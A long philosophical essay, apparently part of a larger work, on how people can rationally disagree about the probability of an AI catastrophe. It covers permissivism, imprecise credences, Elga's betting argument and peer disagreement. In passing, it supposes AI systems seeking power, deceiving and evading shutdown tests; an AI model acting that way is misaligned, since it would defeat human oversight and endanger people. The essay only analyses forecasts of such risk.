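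In White's best-known argument, a juror knows that the evidence makes it rational to believe that the defendant is guilty and equally rational to believe that he is innocent. She could weigh the evidence, or she could take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. Either way she will end up with a rational belief, and White thinks weighing the evidence gives her no better reason to expect a true one. Yet forming a belief by taking a pill is absurd, so White concludes that the evidence could not have permitted both beliefs. He also argues that evidence can't point in two directions at once, since whatever supports guilt counts against innocence. Defenders of uniqueness add that if both beliefs were rational, it is hard to see what would be wrong with a juror switching between them every hour without learning anything.

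Thomas Kelly, in *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2014), draws on William James's observation that people want both to believe truths and to avoid believing falsehoods. Someone who cares more about the first will form a belief on less evidence, and Kelly doubts that there is one rational balance between the two aims. This explains how two jurors can differ over whether to convict. It helps less with the sceptic and the researcher, because people who require different amounts of evidence before they believe something could still give it the same probability. Kelly also observes that uniqueness is most plausible when the only attitudes are belief, disbelief and suspension of judgement. With exact probabilities, a defender of uniqueness has to say that if 20% is rational, 20.1% is not.

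Miriam Schoenfield's reply, in *Permission to Believe* (2014), appeals to epistemic standards, a person's way of getting from evidence to credences. A juror who trusts her own standards expects them to lead her to the truth more often than a pill that gave her a belief at random, so she has a reason to weigh the evidence. She can also accept that someone with other standards is rational. Critics answer that she would have trusted those other standards just as much if she had grown up with them. Schoenfield thinks this should worry her only if the evidence permits only one response. This matters for AI risk because many of the experts in the 2022 tournament, and few of the superforecasters, had ties to the effective altruism movement. If both sides' standards are rational, an expert who discovers that her friends shaped hers needn't change her estimate. But people who read tea leaves also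 trust their methods, so Schoenfield's reply works only for standards that are already rational.

In *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently* (2019), Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec answer White with an example they call the Reasoning Room. Ten people have the same evidence but reason about it in different ways. On every question, nine of them reach the correct conclusion and the tenth reaches the opposite one. Nobody can predict who will be wrong, but each person is wrong equally often. Each person's reasoning is therefore right 90% of the time, while a pill that picked one of the two answers at random would be right only half the time. This gives them a good reason to think for themselves, even though they know that someone with the same evidence will disagree. If one of them learns that the other nine disagree with her, she has new evidence and should change her mind.

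This is a good answer to the pill argument, but it depends on a track record. The people in the room know that they are right nine times out of ten. Nobody has such a record for human extinctions, so neither the sceptic nor the researcher can show that her way of reasoning is more reliable than the pill. Superforecasters have a record on shorter-term questions, but the experts disagree partly about whether it carries over to this one.

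### Whether permissivism covers a gap this wide

Many people who accept that 20% and 25% could both be reasonable would hesitate to say the same of 0.12% and 20%, whose odds differ by a factor of about 208. If a coin is either fair or two-headed, each toss that lands heads has a Bayes factor of 2 in favour of the two-headed coin. Someone who started at 0.12% would have to see nearly eight heads in a row to reach 20%.

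Although their probabilities differ, the sceptic and the researcher both initially expect no catastrophe. After shared evidence with a Bayes factor of 10, the researcher thinks a catastrophe more likely than not, while the sceptic still puts it at about 1%. So even a cautious permissivist who accepts both starting points, and tells both people to follow Bayes' rule, must allow that the same evidence can justify belief in one person and disbelief in the other.

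Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, argues that permissivists have a problem at the limits of the permitted range. Suppose the range is 0.1% to 30%, and the sceptic's credence is 0.12%. She can't be sure exactly where the lower limit is. If it is really 0.2%, her credence is irrational, whereas 3% is almost certainly rational. It seems odd to keep a credence while believing that another is more likely to be rational. But if nobody can rationally hold a credence at the limit, that credence wasn't in the permitted range. A permissivist could reply that the sceptic wants to be accurate about AI, not to be sure of staying within the permitted range, and that by her standards 3% is too high. Only someone with a definite reason for 0.12% can give this reply, and forecasters of very small probabilities often lack one.

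The best argument that such a wide gap between estimates could be reasonable is that it may come from many smaller disagreements. If a catastrophe requires ten steps, someone who gives each step a 51% chance, given the ones before, arrives at a 0.12% chance of catastrophe, while someone who gives each 85% arrives at 20%. Reasonable people might well differ that much on a single step, such as whether a company would notice a dangerous flaw in time.

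But the final probabilities differ by more than a hundredfold only if the same person gives 85%, and the other 51%, at all ten steps. If a coin toss decided who gave the higher figure at each step, many of the differences would cancel, and the final probabilities would be within a factor of three of each other about two times in three. A gap of more than a hundredfold therefore suggests that something influences all of each person's judgements in the same direction. It could be a general view of how fragile the world is, as the tournament's forecasts for other dangers suggested. If such a view is a permissible starting point, the disagreement need not involve a mistake, but if it is a habit of alarm or complacency, at least one person has made the same mistake at every step.

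Permissivism may also fail to clear both sides of fault in the debate over AI risk. Walker argues in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* that in many philosophical disputes it can't clear every party. Many participants in the AI risk debate say that the other side's number is unreasonable, and if permissivism applies to their disagreement, they are wrong about that.

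### Why more evidence may not help in time

Bayesians often say that priors matter less as evidence accumulates. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a precise version in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for everything they might ever observe, and let x₁, x₂, … be their observations in order. The theorem has these conditions:

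- Both people see the same observations, and the sequence has no end.
- Both update by conditioning on what they see, as Bayes' rule requires.
- Whenever P gives an event probability zero, Q does too.

Then Q assigns probability 1 to the following:

sup |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)| → 0 as n → ∞

A stands for any event about the future, and "sup" means the largest gap over all such events, or the limit the gaps approach if there is no largest gap. Q is certain that the two people's forecasts will eventually become as close as anyone likes. Both people are certain of this if they agree exactly about which events have probability zero.

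The effect is easy to see in a case that repeats. Suppose that an optimist and a pessimist estimate the chance that a new type of pump fails in its first year. The optimist's prior has the same weight as having seen one failure in 833 pumps, and the pessimist's has the same weight as one failure in five. Each adds the real results to these imaginary ones:

| Pumps observed | Failures | Optimist's estimate for the next pump | Pessimist's estimate |
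|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.12% | 20% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.21% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.60% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.93% | 1.01% |

The optimist and the pessimist began as far apart as the sceptic and the researcher, and after 10,000 pumps they almost agree. But humanity will probably develop advanced AI for the first time only once. If it went badly, there might be no one left to revise the estimates. If it went well, and the optimist and the pessimist counted that as one pump that didn't fail, their estimates would still be 0.12% and 17%.

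Smaller events, such as test results and accidents, do come in a long sequence, so two people who watch them should gradually agree about what the next test will find. But they may still disagree about what the tests imply for the catastrophe, as Blake and Yael would. The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes. Rosenberg and colleagues report that one sceptic forecast 0.0000001%, which isn't zero and so can satisfy the third condition. That sceptic would still need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10 million to reach even 1%. By the end of 2100 everyone still alive will presumably agree on whether AI caused a catastrophe this century, but only because they will have seen whether it happened.

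### Trust in long arguments

The two groups in the adversarial collaboration also differed over how much to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. This is a difference in standards of evidence, because it concerns how much weight a whole kind of reasoning deserves. A simple model shows how much it could explain. Let t be the probability that the theoretical argument for AI risk is sound. Suppose that a sound argument would make a catastrophe by 2100 50% likely, and that without it the risk would be 0.1%. The overall probability is then:

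p = 0.5t + 0.001(1 − t)

Someone who gives t = 40% arrives at 20%. To arrive at 0.12%, the sceptic has to give t = 0.04%, or one in 2,500. That is far more doubt than caution about long arguments would explain. If she thought that one such argument in twenty was sound, she would arrive at 2.6%.

She has two ways to defend the lower number. She may object to this argument specifically, as some sceptics did in arguing that deception and violence have serious drawbacks for an AI, or that systems trained on human data would probably learn human values. Or she may think that even if the argument is sound, a catastrophe this century is unlikely because AI will take centuries to displace people. If a sound argument implied a risk of only 1% by 2100, she could reach 0.12% with t at about 2%.

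One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary defended the general distrust of long, complicated arguments about the future. Such arguments are usually wrong, the commenter wrote, and one that fails to persuade intelligent people with a good record of prediction is probably not an exception. The commenter added that philosophy is full of arguments with plausible premises that convince their proponents and hardly anyone else. Those concerned about AI risk could answer that this distrust would have made people dismiss any correct warning about something new.

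The philosopher Robert Fogelin described disputes like this in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985). Ordinary arguments work because the parties share many beliefs and ways of settling disagreements. A disagreement is deep when it comes from a clash between the parties' basic principles. The parties may be unbiased, consistent and careful, and answer every ordinary criticism, yet share nothing that could settle the matter. Fogelin thought that argument could not resolve such disputes, leaving only other kinds of persuasion. Abortion was one of his examples.

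Blake came close to describing the AI debate this way. He found it hard to argue productively about whether AI systems would seek power, and quoted a researcher's observation that people can check most theories by experiment or mathematics, but that neither is available for AI risk. If people concerned about AI risk accept a chain of reasoning as good evidence and sceptics require a demonstration, another chain of reasoning won't help resolve their disagreement.

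Fogelin's critics doubt that any dispute is so hopeless. In a 1986 reply, Andrew Lugg argued that people with little common ground can create more by talking and investigating together. The participants in the AI project already shared a good deal. They all expressed their views as probabilities, and the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. Their disagreement about how far to trust long arguments may not be one of basic principle, because researchers can study it. The Forecasting Research Institute proposes testing whether people who trust theoretical arguments make more accurate forecasts. If those people forecast less accurately, the concerned participants would have a reason to lower their estimates even if they rejected the sceptics' standards.

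Feldman objected in 2005 that even a deep disagreement has a rational resolution, because both sides should suspend judgement if neither can give the other a good reason. This advice is clear for someone deciding whether to believe a claim, but harder to apply to a probability. Suspending judgement about an AI catastrophe can't mean giving it a 50% chance, which is higher than most people worried about AI risk would defend, and it isn't obvious that any other single number would express it better.

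## Probabilities that are ranges instead of numbers

A range of probabilities might express suspended judgement about an AI catastrophe, even if no single number does. On this view, today's evidence is too weak to justify any exact probability, including the sceptic's 0.12% and the researcher's 20%.

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) illustrates the appeal of this view before rejecting it. A stranger in the street takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should an onlooker be that the next object will be toothpaste? Nobody has statistics on what such people carry, and the situation has no symmetry like that of a coin or a die. Any exact answer, such as 54%, seems wrong. A better brain or a faster computer wouldn't help, because the evidence would still be uninformative.

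### How a range works

Many philosophers represent this state of mind as an imprecise credence, which is a set of probability functions. Each function gives an exact probability to every claim and obeys the rules of probability. Write P for the set and C for the catastrophe. The person's credence in C is then the set of all the values that the functions give it:

P(C) = {p(C) : p belongs to P}

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens the functions to members of a committee, and Carr (2019) describes the committee as deciding by unanimous vote. The person definitely thinks that one event is likelier than another only if every function gives it a higher probability. If the functions rank the two events differently, it is indeterminate which one she thinks is likelier.

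When new evidence arrives, Bayes' rule updates each member of the set separately. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe ranges from 0.1% to 20% across the set, and a worrying test result has a Bayes factor of 10 for every member.

- The lowest member's odds go from 1:999 to 10:999, which is 0.99%.
- The highest member's odds go from 1:4 to 10:4, which is 71%.

The new range is about 1% to 71%, much wider in percentage points than the old one.

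Evidence can even turn a single number into a range. Suppose all the members put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and evaluators are about to test whether AI systems can evade shutdown. One member thinks a positive result is 60% likely if a catastrophe is coming and 20% likely if it isn't. Another reverses these figures, perhaps because evaluators who can catch the behaviour will probably prevent the catastrophe.

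| | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 5% | 5% |
| If the systems can evade shutdown | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| If they can't | 2.6% | 9.5% |

The members will disagree afterwards whatever the evaluators find. Philosophers call this widening from 5% to a range "dilation". Roger White objected in 2010 that someone who knows she will end up with a range, whatever she learns, should have that range already. Defenders of imprecision can answer that no member has done anything odd, since each one's 5% is the weighted average of its two possible later figures.

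People can also have a range because they don't know how two things are related. Suppose someone is 70% confident that AI systems will become able to take control from people, and 40% confident that some of the most capable systems will have goals that favor doing so. If she has no view on whether one makes the other more likely, the probability that both are true could be anything from 10% to 40%. To give an exact figure, she would have to assume how the two are related, and she has no evidence for that.

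### Uncertainty that averages out

It is easy to confuse an imprecise credence with a probability distribution over probabilities. Suppose a doctor knows that her patient has one of two infections and thinks them equally likely. One kills 0.1% of patients and the other kills 20%. She can work out the patient's chance of dying:

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.05%

If she had only the set containing 0.1% and 20%, with no weights attached, she couldn't calculate an average.

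Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* uses such weights. In a survey for the essay, 42 people interested in AI risk estimated the probability of each of six steps towards a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AI, assuming that someone builds human-level AI or better. Bates then simulated the combined risk 5,000 times, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Their simple average was perhaps 15%, but their geometric mean was 1.6%, which Bates presents as the best estimate of the risk.

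The simple average is the right one for estimating the probability of a catastrophe, for the same reason as in the doctor's case. Out of 1,000 patients like hers, about 100 would die, but the geometric mean of 0.1% and 20% is 1.4%, which would lead her to expect 14 deaths. If the computer picks the answers for different steps independently, the average of the products should equal the product of the average answers (18.7%), apart from chance variation. Uncertainty about each step therefore doesn't by itself lower the overall risk. In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates defended the geometric mean (of odds) as a default but accepted that there was a reasonable argument for the simple average.

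Both summaries produce a single number, and both assume the survey answers are the right weights. Someone who thinks the evidence supports no particular probability of a catastrophe will probably think it supports no particular weights either.

### Why some philosophers prefer ranges

The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2010 that exact credences usually go beyond the evidence. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, explains the argument with three urns of 100 marbles each. The first holds 50 black and 50 white marbles. The second holds only black and white marbles, in unknown proportions. The colours in the third are unknown.

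The chance of drawing a black marble from the first urn is 50%. The principle of indifference also gives 50% for the second. For the third, the principle's answer depends on how one lists the possibilities, as it did with the factory's cubes. Joyce thinks the problem would remain even if someone found the correct list, because a person who gives exactly 50% for the second urn is acting as if she had information that she lacks. He recommends that she use the set of all probability functions compatible with her evidence.

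A range also shows how much evidence supports a credence. With exact credences, someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and someone who knows nothing about the coin can both give heads 50%, although only the first has much reason for it. Similarly, a forecaster's 3% for an AI catastrophe looks the same as an insurer's 3% for a car accident.

Defenders of exact credences reply that the two people differ in how they respond to new evidence. After a hundred tosses, one more hardly changes the first person's estimate, but it may change the second person's a lot. This is a good answer about belief, but it doesn't explain why many people prefer to bet when they know the odds. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not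 red" than on "not blue". If they were maximising their expected winnings, the first preference would mean that red is more probable than blue, and the second would mean the opposite. No exact probabilities fit both preferences, but a range for blue from 0 to 2/3 allows them.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection is about what a person with a range should do. Suppose her credence that it will rain tomorrow is the range from 10% to 80%. She cares only about money, and she knows that someone will offer her two bets, one straight after the other:

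- Bet A: she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

She won't learn anything about the weather between the two offers. Her expected gains depend on which probability she uses:

| Probability of rain | Bet A | Bet B | Both bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | −$7.50 | $5 |
| 45% | $3.75 | $1.25 | $5 |
| 80% | −$5 | $10 | $5 |

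Elga's argument then runs as follows:

1. Accepting both bets earns $5 whatever the weather, and rejecting both earns nothing. She knows this in advance, so it would be irrational to reject both.
2. Someone with an exact probability would never do so, because Bet A is attractive below 60% and Bet B is attractive above 40%.
3. With a range from 10% to 80%, the members disagree about each bet. The natural rule is that she may then accept or reject it as she likes, which allows her to reject both.
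4. No satisfactory rule prevents this.
5. So a perfectly rational person has exact probabilities.

Step 4 takes up most of the paper. One possible rule is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, 45%, but then she would have to value at exactly $45 a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. It is hard to see how evidence too vague to support an exact probability could support an exact price.

Another rule narrows her range to 60–80% once she has rejected Bet A, so that she will accept Bet B. This changes her opinion about the weather although she has learned nothing about it. A third rule doesn't change her opinion but requires her to make her second choice consistent with her first, either because she has made a plan or because rejecting both bets would be irrational. Elga objects that, after she rejects Bet A, the possible payoffs from Bet B are the same as if nobody had offered her Bet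 A. If she could reasonably reject Bet B when it is the only bet offered, she should also be able to reject it reasonably after rejecting Bet A.

Elga later withdrew part of step 4. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he accepts that one of the rules he had dismissed does work. Under this rule, she chooses the option whose lowest expected gain, across all the members, is highest. If she accepts Bet A, then accepting Bet B as well guarantees $5, while rejecting it leaves her with an expected gain that could be as low as −$5, so she will accept it. If she rejects Bet A, the expected gain from Bet B could be as low as −$7.50, so she will reject that too and earn nothing. She can foresee both outcomes, so she accepts both bets to get the guaranteed $5.

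A disadvantage of this rule is that people who follow it will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. A government, for example, might pay not to see the results of a safety test. Others question Elga's assumptions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his requirements on sequences of choices are too strong, and that people with imprecise credences can choose rationally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they also think his argument would prove too much, since it could equally show that any two good things can be compared.

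Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, answers Elga by treating imprecision as a kind of vagueness. One way to develop this idea is to say that the person's credence, like the vague word "tall", can be made exact in many ways. On every one of them, she should accept at least one bet. So she definitely should accept at least one, even though there is no fact about which one she should accept.

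These replies show that an imprecise credence doesn't have to make someone throw away $5, but they don't provide an agreed rule for making decisions. BSPS's *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* describes a simulation of bets on coins in which players with exact probabilities maximised their expected winnings. No rule for imprecise credences was as popular, so the simulation included nine.

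Ranges are also hard to score. Forecasting tournaments can use scoring rules under which people expect to score best by reporting exactly what they believe. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (*Scoring Imprecise Credences*, 2016) draw on a theorem that no rule can strictly guarantee this for imprecise probabilities. They use the theorem to argue against Joyce, who also holds that credences are rational because of their accuracy.

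Even if Elga is right, he hasn't shown that one probability of an AI catastrophe is correct. He points out that his conclusion is compatible with permissivism. Everyone might have to hold an exact credence, but the evidence could still allow the sceptic to choose 0.12% and the researcher 20%. His argument is about how a person should respond when the evidence doesn't settle a number, and it leaves open whether that ever happens.

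### Ranges that never narrow

Someone with an imprecise credence may also be unable to learn from evidence. In the extreme case, her range for the probability of a catastrophe runs from 0 to 100%. A Bayes factor of 10, or even a million, doesn't change the ends of the range, because multiplying odds of zero or infinity leaves them the same. Every probability in between rises, but lower ones rise to replace it, so the range as a whole doesn't change.

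Vallinder proves that narrower ranges can have a similar problem. Suppose a set contains every ordinary prior whose estimate of the new pump's failure rate is between 0.12% and 20%. One member near the top carries as much weight as data from a million pumps, of which almost 200,000 failed. After 100 failures in 10,000 observed pumps, its estimate falls only from about 20% to 19.8%. A member with the weight of a billion pumps would move even less. Each member will approach the true rate with enough data. But however much data there are, the set contains members whose estimates have hardly moved, so the range as a whole never narrows.

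The obvious remedy is to exclude the functions that change least in response to new evidence, but the evidence doesn't determine where to set the cutoff. Joyce wanted a set of functions to avoid going beyond the evidence. He was willing to accept that someone who knows nothing about a coin can't learn from its tosses, because she also doesn't know how the results should change her mind. Vallinder argues that such cases are typical. If a person starts with every function her evidence doesn't exclude, her range for almost any uncertain claim will run from 0 to 100%, and for many of these claims no later evidence will narrow it. He concludes that people have to choose their initial set partly on subjective grounds.

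A range is not necessarily a neutral summary of what the evidence supports, because someone has to choose its endpoints. One person might choose 0.1% to 20%, while a sceptic might defend 0.001% to 1% and a concerned researcher 5% to 60%. They would then disagree about ranges for much the same reasons they disagreed about single numbers.

### Possibilities that nobody has listed

Most estimates of AI risk start from a list of ways things could go wrong, and the list may be incomplete. In 1900, a careful thinker estimating the chance that a war would destroy civilisation within a century wouldn't have included nuclear weapons. If someone today gives 3% to the routes to an AI catastrophe that she can describe, and anything from nothing to 10% to routes nobody has thought of, her range is 3% to 13%. Unlisted safeguards might also lower the 3%. Evidence is hard to apply to an unlisted possibility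 too, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true, and nobody can work this out for something nobody has described.

In essays published in 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni developed a more general version of this problem, which he calls unawareness. People who want to make the whole future go better are unaware of many consequences of their actions and have only a vague idea of others. He argues that their estimates should therefore be so imprecise that it is indeterminate whether an action does more good than harm. Grilo's forum post on Elga's paper (2026) states the conclusion as "no impartial altruistic justification for preferring any action over another".

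Grilo isn't worried by this argument because it relies on imprecise credences, and Grilo agrees with Elga that credences should be exact. Others might reject the conclusion by assuming that unlisted good and bad consequences roughly cancel out, which is itself a judgement about possibilities nobody has described. The conclusion also covers far more than the chance of an AI catastrophe. A government that mainly wants to protect people now alive has fewer distant consequences to consider, so its range may be narrow enough to use.

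### Whether governments should use the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on these figures. They start from the liberal democratic principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. So if a probability is the reason for restricting AI development, the forecaster has to be able to explain where it came from.

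A probability can be based on past experience, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that no past events are similar enough to an AI catastrophe. It can also be based on a reliable model. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts they have observed, and they can use physics to calculate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of AI risk, because it depends on future technology and on how governments and companies respond. Estimates of AI risk therefore rest on personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the estimates of an AI expert at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th differed by a factor of at least 100. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

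Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past accuracy is also a weak reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk, because a good record on elections is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction, and ordinary scoring hardly detects exaggerated estimates of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports less than 1%. Under a standard logarithmic score, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better.

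They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They do not object to governments using forecasts of nearer, more measurable events, such as AI's effects on employment.

Their argument does not depend on the question being indeterminate. They describe their objection as empirical and accept that someone might in theory justify a number one day. In places, they also seem to claim more knowledge than their argument supports. They suspect the published estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI is very powerful are more likely to enter the field. This bias may well exist, but nobody can tell how far it has raised the estimates without some idea of what the unbiased figure would be.

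In a comment under the essay, a reader objects that if forecasts about AI are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restrictions would increase the risk. They could know that a policy makes something more dangerous without knowing how dangerous it was to begin with, but they would still need good evidence about the policy's effects. The reader adds that a good policy should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. Their opponents can answer that companies building dangerous systems also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it.

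In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in policy. Hickman argues that numerical forecasts make it possible to track who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they complement other tools such as scenario planning. This argument is strong for forecasts that people can soon check but much weaker for forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100, although a number at least makes a forecaster's claim clear.

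### When the range affects a decision

Governments still have to decide what to do about AI if they refuse to use a number. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent $10 trillion of harm if a catastrophe were otherwise going to happen, and it has no side effects. If it costs $5 billion, it is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.05%:

$5 billion / $10 trillion = 0.05%

This precaution is worth taking at every probability from 0.1% to 20%. If it costs $100 billion, it is worth taking only when the risk is above 1%, so the answer depends on which probability in the range is used. A government that turns it down at that price makes the same choice as someone who puts the risk below 1%, even if it refuses to estimate the risk. It may have other reasons, such as the principle about freedom, but it still leaves people exposed to whatever the risk is.

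The rules for imprecise credences differ here on what the government should do. Under the permissive rule, it is free to buy the precaution or not. Under the midpoint rule, it should buy, and the same holds under the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst-case result can change if the precaution has dangers of its own. If restricting AI might delay a defence against pandemics, for example, the worst case may come from restricting it.

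More evidence can settle such a decision without producing an exact probability. A worrying result with a Bayes factor of 10 would raise the lowest probability in the range to 0.99%, just short of the threshold, and a factor of 10.1 would put the whole range above 1%. The range would then still run from just over 1% to more than 70%, but every probability in it would lead to the same decision. A reassuring result would need a Bayes factor of about 1/25 to bring the whole range below 1%.

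People with very different values of p(doom) may also find agreement on how much a precaution would lower the risk, which is what policymakers need to know. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid that people would almost certainly manage to divert. The chance of extinction would be close to zero, but cancelling the diversion because of that low figure would be a disaster. A p(doom) that already assumes future precautions is misleading in the same way.

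The sceptic, who puts the risk at 0.12%, and the researcher, who puts it at 20%, would both buy the precaution against $10 trillion of harm if it cost less than $12 billion, and both would refuse if it cost more than $2 trillion. At prices in between, the researcher would buy it and the sceptic would refuse. If the evidence supports only the range from 0.1% to 20%, it doesn't show which choice is correct.

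## Whether an opponent's disagreement is evidence of error

The sceptic who estimates 0.12% and the researcher who estimates 20% could each treat the other's figure as evidence. If two capable people study the same material and reach very different answers, at least one of them may have made a mistake, and it isn't obvious which.

### Two answers to a restaurant bill

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines five friends who add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split it evenly. One of them does the sum in his head and becomes highly confident that each person owes $43. Another becomes just as confident that it is $45. These two have often done this before, and when they disagreed, they were right equally often. Neither is tired, has drunk more wine than the other, or feels less sure than usual. Christensen thinks the first friend should clearly become less confident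 of $43, and should probably regard the two answers as about equally likely.

These two friends are epistemic peers, meaning people equally well informed about a question and equally able to judge it. On conciliatory views, someone who learns that a peer disagrees should usually move towards the peer's opinion. On steadfast views, she may often keep her own, at least if she reasoned well.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a strong conciliatory position called the equal weight view. If a person thinks, before looking into a question, that she and a friend would be equally likely to be right if they disagreed, she should still think so once they do. Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. Suppose one of them is entitled to be 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she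 should expect to have been right about 70 times and her friend about 30. She would then have strong evidence that she is the better judge, just from comparing her friend's opinions with her own. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that her confidence should be 50% each time.

The equal weight view allows people to keep their own answer in some unusual cases. Suppose two friends work out what each person owes for a modest dinner, and one says $28 while the other says $280. The first can reasonably stick to his answer, because even before doing the sum he would have expected an answer that struck him as absurd to be wrong. But if the other friend finds $28 just as absurd, and each has been right in about half of such disagreements, neither has reason to favour his own answer. Many people on each side of the AI dispute find the other side's figure absurd, so this reaction doesn't support either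 side.

### Whether good reasoning still counts

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two peers study evidence that supports a 20% probability for some claim. One gives 20%, and the other misreads the evidence and gives 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, whatever the evidence supports. Kelly thinks the peer who read the evidence correctly should move less.

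In another of Kelly's examples, the evidence supports 30% confidence in a claim, but one peer is 70% confident and the other 90%. They compare figures and settle on 80%. If the equal weight view is right, 80% is now the rational figure for both, although neither had a good reason for a high figure before they met and neither has learned anything new about the subject.

Kelly holds that even people who reason well should weigh the original evidence together with the opinions that others have formed about it. In another of his examples, a mathematician finds a sound proof of a conjecture, but one colleague after another checks it and declares it flawed. She should lose confidence, because she can't be certain that the mistake is theirs. The more peers there are, the more their opinions count, provided they formed those opinions independently.

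Counting the experts on each side of the AI risk debate shows much less if they didn't form their views independently. A hundred safety researchers who learned the subject from the same few writers provide much less evidence than a hundred people who each worked it out alone. The same is true of superforecasters who have read and discussed one another's reasoning, as those in the 2022 tournament did.

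Kelly's advice is also hard to follow, because whoever judged the evidence better should move less, and the researcher and the sceptic each think they judged it better. In *Disagreement*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Christensen compares such people to a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport, then notices that she is flying high enough to be short of oxygen, which impairs complex thinking but leaves people feeling clear-headed. She would be irrational to dismiss the worry by relying on the same calculation. Christensen thinks that a person should judge who is more likely to be wrong without using the reasoning in dispute, though he admits that he has no precise formulation of this principle that satisfies him. The Swarthmore Phoenix's *Philosopher Urges Epistemological Conciliation* (2007) reports his view that if, judged this way, a person's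 own error explains the disagreement as well as her friend's error does, she should move towards her friend's position.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues in *Persistent disagreement* that people who can easily dismiss a peer's opinion lose a way of finding their own mistakes, because the disagreement then gives them no reason to check their work or look for more evidence.

### Moving without having made a mistake

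In 2007 Christensen connected conciliation with uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence supports exactly one attitude. He imagined two doctors with the same patient and records. One is 65% confident in the first of two diagnoses and 35% in the second. The other reverses these figures because she gives less weight to simplicity and more to fit with the data. Christensen thought the first doctor would be wrong to prescribe the extremely painful treatment for the first diagnosis while admitting that his colleague's figures had just as much support. In Christensen's view, the doctor should either think that she has weighed the evidence badly or move his confidence towards hers.

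He has since changed his mind about the connection. In the interview with Marshall, he imagines two weather forecasters who disagree about tomorrow's rain. An oracle assures them that both forecasts are perfectly rational responses to the data. But when they disagreed in the past, the second forecaster was right at least as often as the first. The first still has a reason to become less confident, because he wants to be right about the rain as well as rational. That reason depends on how reliable each of them is, and two rational people may or may not be equally reliable.

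If Christensen is right, an opponent's estimate can be a reason to revise one's own even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose the evidence permits both a sceptic's 0.12% and a researcher's 20% as the probability of an AI catastrophe. The catastrophe will still either happen or not, and the sceptic might do well to take account of the researcher's opinion. So an argument that both should revise their estimates would not show that either had reasoned badly. Weather forecasters, however, can compare their past forecasts with the weather, and nobody has such a record for extinctions.

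### Why AI risk is unlike the bill

The two friends at the restaurant can settle their disagreement with a calculator. They agree that the method is to add 20% and divide by five, so at least one of them must have made a mistake. Nobody can look up the answer to the question about AI, and the researcher and the sceptic also disagree about the method. The researcher relies on theoretical arguments and the sceptic on how slowly the world has usually changed, so they could get different answers even if both applied their methods perfectly.

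Elga thinks this sort of entanglement often prevents opponents from counting each other as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about whether people have souls, about the treatment of terminally ill infants, and about the place of rights in ethics, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. Ann can regard Beth as intelligent, honest and well informed without thinking her equally likely to be right, so the equal weight view doesn't require Ann to move halfway toward Beth's position.

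The same can happen with AI risk. Even if the researcher sets aside her reasoning about the final probability, she still thinks the sceptic is wrong about how soon AI will displace people, whether AI systems will seek power, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how much weight a theoretical argument deserves. She will therefore expect the sceptic to be wrong about the catastrophe too, and the sceptic will expect the same of her.

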